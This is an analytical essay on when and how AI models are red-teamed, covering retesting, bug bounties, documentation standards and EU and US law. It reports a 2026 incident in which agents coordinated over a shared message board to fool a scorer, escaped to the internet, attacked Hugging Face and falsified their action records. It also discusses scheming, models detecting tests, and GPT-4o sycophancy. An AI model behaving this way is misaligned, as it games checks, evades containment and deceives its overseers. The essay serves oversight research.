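The UK AI Security Institute suggests several triggers for repeat testing. A company could test again when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, even in the middle of training. It could also test after a major change to a released system, such as adding web search or letting customers train the model further. Outside developments can also be a reason to retest, since new agent software may get better performance from a model than its developer did. Companies can easily overlook outside developments because nothing in their own systems has changed.

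### What each stage can catch

Tests during training can catch behaviour that later training hides. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and conceals its intentions or abilities. A scheming model can escape detection after training if it misbehaves only when it can get away with it and its reasoning is too obscure for people to work out what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may not meet both conditions. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

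Testers could attack a series of saved checkpoints, inspect the training material, or review how the company responded to warning signs. Inspecting the material can reveal the causes of bad behavior as well as the behavior itself. If a badly designed task rewards a model for cheating, attacks on the finished model might expose the cheating, but the testers would have to guess where it came from. However, tests during training provide little evidence of how dangerous the finished model will be, because its abilities are still growing and the company may not have built its filters yet.

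The main risks of internal use differ from those the public faces. An employee is unlikely to want help growing a virus, but an agent inside the company may be able to reach source code and the systems that train other models. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned agent could try to corrupt its successor. So before employees start using a model, a red team should check whether agents stay within their permissions and whether anyone notices when they don't.

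METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises the habit of treating unreleased models as completely safe. It says testing before release can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and is probably necessary but not sufficient. It also argues that training a model is much harder to reverse than using or releasing one, and recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities before they train it.

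Companies differ on when outside testers finish their work. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun, while Meta's finished with Muse Spark before such use began. The institute's grading sheet gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's own staff may have tested GPT-5.5 earlier, so the late finish doesn't show that employees were using an untested model. But if internal use posed a danger that only the outside testers would have noticed, the company was already exposed to it. The institute advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread.

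Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said at a briefing that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that too little red teaming was potentially a factor in some recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). He didn't name a case, so this is an informed suspicion rather than a finding.

Testers can't attack the finished model together with its filters and the product around it until just before release, so they can't find out until then whether someone with an ordinary account will get the virus answer. This is also the company's last chance to fix a flaw before the public can exploit it.

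Tests after release can draw on how people use the model and on jailbreaks posted online. They can also cover tools that didn't exist at launch. But by the time testers find a problem, it may already have harmed someone.

### The version problem

A result holds for the checkpoint that testers attacked but may not hold for later ones, because further training can change a model in ways nobody intended. In SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, an early variant rarely refused a dangerous task, while an updated one always refused. That update made the model safer, but training meant to make a model more useful to biologists could make it less safe.

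Small risks add up when a company updates a model often. Suppose it releases an update every month, and each one has an independent 5% chance of weakening the safeguards around the virus question. The chance that at least one of 12 updates does so is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

A company that tested only the original release could be relying on a safeguard that stopped working months ago. If it retested after every update, it would probably find the weakness within days. The 5% figure is invented, and a careful company's may be much lower, but the company would have to retest to know.

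In the Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions of their flagship models that went through the final round of safety tests. Z.ai gave the same answer, but it is worth little because the company published no details of any such tests. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round and called the changes very minor. If they were that small, most of the results probably still hold, but outsiders cannot check.

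Even when a company releases the version tested in the final round, some results in the system card may come from earlier versions. The UK institute tested one pre-release checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking and an unreleased checkpoint for signs of misalignment. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the company should then repeat the most important attacks on the version it releases. This should take much less time than the first round, since the testers already have their methods.

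### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a danger that appeared before release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest independent account. OpenAI was running a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. Some were unintentionally given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for other agents through a shared software service.

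The roughly 1,200 agents on this message board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised large projects to fool the automated scorer, and some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR concluded that the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

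Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR accepted no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that the investigators had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents under investigation. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events from June 26 to July 13, so most of what is known about the preceding weeks comes from the company.

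OpenAI's own technical report lists a series of warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | In training runs, an agent with an impossible task tries to get internet access, and others begin leaving notes for one another | None described |
| May 26 | Agents get onto the internet through the shared service; around this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | None described |
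| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI takes the service offline and adds restrictions, then resumes hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems | It investigates and informs Hugging Face the next day |

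The agents set up a new message board on July 8, one day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

### Would earlier red teaming have caught it?

In September, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. This is almost certainly right about the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never intended to release, so the model would not have had a final check before launch. The other OpenAI model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran only a small share of the agents.

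A test of a finished product could even have given false reassurance. OpenAI says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had switched safeguards off for the hacking test to measure the models' full ability. A clean result with those guardrails on would therefore have revealed nothing about the danger inside the company.

Earlier red teaming might not have prevented the attack. A red team might have discovered that the models could carry it out, but Barry (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, says that experts' assessments and hacking benchmarks already suggested this. Another test of ability would therefore have added little.

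A red team could have learned more by testing how agents behave when they cannot complete a task honestly. In the May training runs, agents tried to get around their restrictions unprovoked, so testers who gave agents impossible tasks and read the transcripts would probably have seen the same behavior. They might also have caught a problem in the training itself. OpenAI says the prototype trained while agents had access to an unintended message board, so it may have learned then how useful such a board can be.

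The scale of the cooperation would have been harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she began the inquiry expecting a few separate breakouts, or several helpers working for one agent. Even an expert who already knew about the attack misjudged its form, so a red team working months earlier would probably not have designed a test for 1,200 cooperating agents. It might still have found cooperation on a smaller scale by letting many agents run side by side.

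Even if red teaming had found the problem, OpenAI would still have needed to respond well. It had evidence of forbidden internet access in May and of a serious compromise on July 5, yet it resumed testing two days later. The company says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board at the time. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. A formal red-team finding might have reached those leaders more reliably than an alert to on-call staff.

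This makes Apollo Research's point about timing less relevant than its argument that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model, including how a company reacts to worrying behaviour, as on the model itself. A red team can test these controls and procedures too. For example, it could stage a harmless escape and see whether the monitors detect it and whether anyone stops the run.

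Such an exercise would need repeating. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Because the July attack began in a safety test, a company that tests more dangerous models at earlier stages also needs stronger containment from the start.

### Bug bounties as continuing tests

Bug bounties can keep outsiders testing a model after the hired red team finishes. The EU's code of practice lists them as one way to monitor a model once it is on the market. How well they work depends on how long they run and what they pay for. The table gives the terms the Future of Life Institute recorded as of early June 2026.

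| Company | Duration and participation | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ongoing, private | Jailbreaks of filters for harmful biological questions; security flaws | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology bounty | April 23 to June 22, 2026, by invitation or application | Biological jailbreaks | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Google | Ongoing, open | Certain AI vulnerabilities and abuse problems, including "rogue actions" | $20,000 |
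| Meta | Ongoing, open | Privacy and security problems | $30,000 |
| xAI | Ongoing | Conventional security flaws, not model behaviour | About $20,000 |

Anthropic's programme is the closest to a continuing safeguard test. If a change to the company's biological filters introduces a new weakness, participants have a reason to find it, and they can still earn a reward after someone else has claimed one. However, the programme is narrow. Getting Claude to help plan a cyberattack would apparently fall outside its rules for model safety.

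OpenAI's biology bounty lasted much longer than the two to three weeks its outside testers had before release, but it was still closer to a long one-off check than to an ongoing programme. An attacker could still have used a jailbreak invented on June 23, when it was too late to claim the reward. Only the first person to answer all five test questions with a universal jailbreak could win the full $25,000, though OpenAI offered smaller sums for partial successes at its discretion. After an early winner, other participants would have had less reason to continue. Repeating the bounty for every major release would make it a programme, at least for biology.

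The xAI and Meta bounties have no end date, but neither covers ordinary jailbreaks. For red teaming, two months of paid attacks on the right target are more useful than a bounty that runs for years but excludes that target.

A bounty that nobody wins is also difficult to interpret without knowing how many people tried, how expert they were and how long they spent. Anthropic estimated the hours that participants spent attacking its early classifiers, and other companies could publish similar estimates.

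### Delays and stale tests

Companies compete to release models quickly, but Apollo Research says that even in a programme with many rounds, only tests of the final or near-final checkpoint have to delay a release. Assessments during training can run while training continues, and rounds after release cause no delay. A serious finding could still force a company to stop, but testing has little point unless the company would act on such a finding.

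Secrecy is probably the larger obstacle to outside testing during training, because details of how a company trains its models are among its most valuable assets. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the material a company used between two nearby checkpoints that behave very differently. Its current pilot at OpenAI will cover both training and internal use.

Repeated tests can also become less informative. If a company trains each new model to resist last year's jailbreaks, those attacks will fail even if new ones would succeed just as easily. Nasr and colleagues found this weakness in defences trained on earlier attacks.

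Models may also learn to recognise tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, so a model's score may improve partly because it recognises the tests.

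A company can check whether its attacks have gone stale by running both old and new ones in every round. Suppose last year's attacks succeeded 20% of the time. If they now succeed 1% of the time, but new attacks by equally skilled testers succeed 18% of the time, the model has mostly learned to resist the old attacks. If both sets succeed only 1% of the time, the model's safeguards have probably improved. An old attack that starts working again also shows that an update has undone a repair.

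Even with new attacks, repeated tests gradually lose their value as warnings if the developer trains away the alarming signs after every round. Apollo Research describes a developer that sees alarming statements in a model's written reasoning and responds by training it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it after every round becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide what it is thinking. A company can slow the tests' decline by keeping some of them out of training and having people who don't train the model decide when to use them.

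## Records, fixes and audits

A company can rerun last year's attacks only if somebody wrote them down. It also needs records to check that a fix worked and to explain to a regulator why it went ahead with a release.

### What a usable record contains

If a red team gets a correct answer to the virus question, a usable record might contain these invented details. Two virologists and an experienced jailbreaker spent 60 hours on the March 3 checkpoint, looking for help that a biology graduate could use. All filters were on, and the team knew how they worked. An indirect approach over many messages succeeded in 4 of 90 attempts, and both virologists rated the finding critical. Engineers changed the filter a week later. The same team then spent 40 hours attacking the new version without success, and a second team that hadn't seen the original attack also failed. The head of safety delayed the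 release by ten days and signed a note explaining why.

The second team matters because engineers may have blocked only the route the first team found. The signed note shows that the finding reached someone with the power to act on it.

The closest thing to a standard for such records is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers the reporting of benchmark results on chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere before setting out its 28 criteria. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for partial compliance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the standard is not sufficient for red teaming, and comparing it with the invented record shows where it falls short.

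| Item in a red-teaming record | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Threat tested | The capability, the type of attacker and the route to harm |
| Version | The exact version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Testers and their skills | Details of the people who grade answers or provide a human comparison, but not of attackers |
| Hours | Time allowed for interpreting results before release, but not time spent attacking |
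| Access | Partly covered by the questions on safeguards and elicitation |
| Method | Elicitation techniques in sufficient detail |
| Findings and their severity | Scores, uncertainty and overall conclusions about risk, but no severity rating for each finding |
| Fixes | Nothing |
| Retests | Number of runs and results under other conditions, but no test of a fix |
| Effect on the release decision | Conclusions about risk and any notable disagreements over the results |

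Most of the gaps make sense for a benchmark, which has no attackers and produces a score rather than a list of flaws to repair, but a red-teaming standard would have to fill them.

It should also adopt one of STREAM's better ideas and state before the test what each result would mean. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a company decides in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence against expert-level ability, because human novices score 60%. A red team could likewise agree in advance that one correct answer to the virus question within 100 expert hours means the safeguards aren't ready. Without such a rule, a company can dismiss an unwelcome result as unimportant after seeing it.

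### Missing or withheld

Some details of red teaming would help an attacker, so a gap in a public report isn't always a fault. The exact wording of a working jailbreak and a correct answer to the virus question should stay private. But it is hard to see how anyone could misuse the number of testers, their professions, the hours they spent or the date of the checkpoint. A company that leaves these out can't plausibly cite safety, though it may have commercial reasons.

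STREAM handles dangerous details well. A company can leave them out of its public report without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the report. One of McCaslin and colleagues' sample entries blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the approximate length of the missing passages and how hard the question was compared with the rest of the test, so readers learn how demanding the test was without learning about the weapon.

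Companies already share many evaluation details privately with outside bodies, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Publishing a statement about those details would take the outside body little extra work. Without one, readers can't tell whether experts have checked a result privately or nobody has checked it.

### Two system cards compared

Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 were Anthropic's and xAI's flagship models when the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its Summer 2026 index. Both companies have since released newer models, but comparing these two shows how much documentation can differ. The entries come from the institute's survey and its grading sheets, which condense the system cards and other company documents.

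| Item | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat tested | Help with known biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment | Dangerous capabilities, but not AI research |
| Version | Final safety tests on the released version; some outside tests on earlier checkpoints | No survey answer |
| Testers and their skills | Nine biology experts, two chemistry experts and the UK AI Security Institute | No outside testers specified |
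| Hours | Not specified for outside testers | Nothing on outside testing |
| Access | Model with fewer refusals for weapons and AI research tests | Model with fewer refusals for dangerous-capability tests |
| Method | Extended reasoning in most weapons tests, ten trials per hacking challenge, several kinds of tools | Computing time, repeated attempts and tools not listed |
| Findings | Good at combining published research, weak at tasks that need a new approach | Nothing on AI research |
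| Link to the release decision | Thresholds that the index says should be quantitative | No procedure that connects a breached threshold to a release decision |

Anthropic's record is much better, but its entries don't show even roughly how long each of the eleven experts spent on the model. A month of work by each expert would provide far stronger evidence than an afternoon.

xAI could fill most of the gaps in its column without revealing anything dangerous. For example, knowing whether testers gave Grok a web browser, or how many times they let it try each task, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A rater should treat these items as missing unless xAI gives a reason for withholding them.

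The table has no rows for fixes and retests because none of the index's six Risk Assessment indicators covers them. A company that fixed every flaw its testers found and then retested each fix would get no separate credit for doing so. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, records a flaw, OpenAI's fix and the retest.

### How testers' doubts about GPT-4o got lost

A finding can be on record and still have no effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

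OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like the update. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said its behaviour felt slightly off.

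These staff were not a red team, which OpenAI lists separately. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

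Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right, and the good A/B result was almost no evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a flattering model would pass at least as easily as an honest one.

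The testers' impressions weren't strong evidence either. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and that testers say something feels off about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. After such a remark, the chance of a serious flaw is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

These figures are invented, but a 25% chance would easily justify spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed, though not abandoning the update. The delay would have done little harm, since users already had a version that worked.

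In a sound process, OpenAI would first have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them. It would then have put similar questions to the old and new versions and had people compare the answers without knowing which version gave each one. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it was an obvious risk to test for. One named person would have been responsible for resolving the concern before launch, and anyone who overruled the concern would have had to write down why.

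The company should also have kept a log of such remarks and their outcomes. After a few dozen updates, it could have replaced the invented 60% and 20% with figures from the log and known how seriously to take its testers' remarks.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on testers' judgment even when the A/B results looked good. The first promise turns a finding into a permanent test, which is similar to feeding red-team findings into risk models, a practice SaferAI rewards. The second and third are harder to keep, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. That was a security failure rather than a product launch, but again people had noticed a problem and the response was too weak.

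### What the law requires

Of the four main sets of rules, the EU's come closest to requiring red teaming. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies one way to comply. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. It lists red teaming only as an example of a suitable method. But Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example from jailbreaking, which would be hard to do without something most people would call red teaming.

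Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires companies to match the abilities of likely attackers and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers by underperforming. The Code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, somewhat longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave their outside testers.

The Code's reporting rules are the most detailed of the four. Before release, a company must normally give the EU's AI Office a report that includes all relevant evaluation results and explains how the company tested and scored the model and what access and resources its testers had. In the report, the company must also justify its decision to release the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years. It has to publish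 only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company complies with the AI Act if it follows the Code. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

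California's SB 53 requires much less. Its main duties for developers, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, don't mention red teaming. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use them. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

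SB 53 helps readers tell missing information from withheld information. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

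The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of these duties, including the rules on redaction, often in the same words. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version does not.

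Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, and that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The law also contains rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

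| Rules | Is red teaming required? | What must the company report? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, in substance | Full results to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Act in force, Code voluntary; enforcement powers due to start in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Only if the company's framework promises it | Public summaries of risk assessments and results | In force since January 2026; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
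| New York RAISE Act | Only if the company's framework promises it | Public summaries of risk assessments and results | Takes effect January 1, 2027, so no enforcement yet |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only if the company's framework promises it | Public summaries, plus audit results | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028; no enforcement yet |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' documents about themselves to independent verification. That is true, but a company with weak rules can pass by following them, so the audit is only as useful as the framework. If the framework commits the company to 100 hours of attack by qualified virologists, the auditor can ask for the time sheets and the virologists' names. Most of the frameworks SaferAI scored include no commitment to search for unknown risks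 before release, and unless companies add one by 2028, auditors will have no such commitment to check.

A company can also weaken its promises. California law gives it 30 days to publish a materially changed framework and a justification, but that section of the law sets no minimum for what the new version must promise about testing. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. Companies could weaken or drop their promises about red teaming too.

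### Does documentation reward paperwork?

One objection to judging red teaming by its documentation is that worse testing can score higher. Suppose one company has five generalists attack a model for 40 minutes each and describes the exercise perfectly, while another has three experts attack it for two months and publishes two sentences. The first company would score far higher, although the second did the better testing. McCaslin and colleagues accept that their own standard, STREAM, has this limitation. It measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report can satisfy it even if the evaluations are highly flawed.

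The objection is right about the score but not about the record, because the first company's report states that its test lasted 40 minutes, which an expert can quickly see isn't enough. A rater can avoid the mistake by first checking whether the record contains enough to judge the test, and then judging the test. The first company's record contains enough, and it shows that the test was inadequate. The second company's record contains too little to judge its two months of expert work, but the company can easily fix that, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria.

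Paperwork could do more damage over time by changing which tests companies run. If raters count hours and prompts, companies will produce more of both. Open-ended testing would suffer most, because its results are often odd incidents that don't fit a standard form. The remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off would have had no place on a form with a field only for attack success rate. A good template needs space for concerns that testers can't yet explain, and for what anyone did about them.

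A company could also write a misleading record. California and New York both prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can still mislead by publishing its most flattering examples. The EU's Code addresses this by requiring at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the grader judged 10% of the answers wrongly, the chance that at least one of the five samples includes a wrong grade is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance rises to 99.5%. The person reading the samples must be able to recognise a wrong grade, so checking the virus question requires a virologist.
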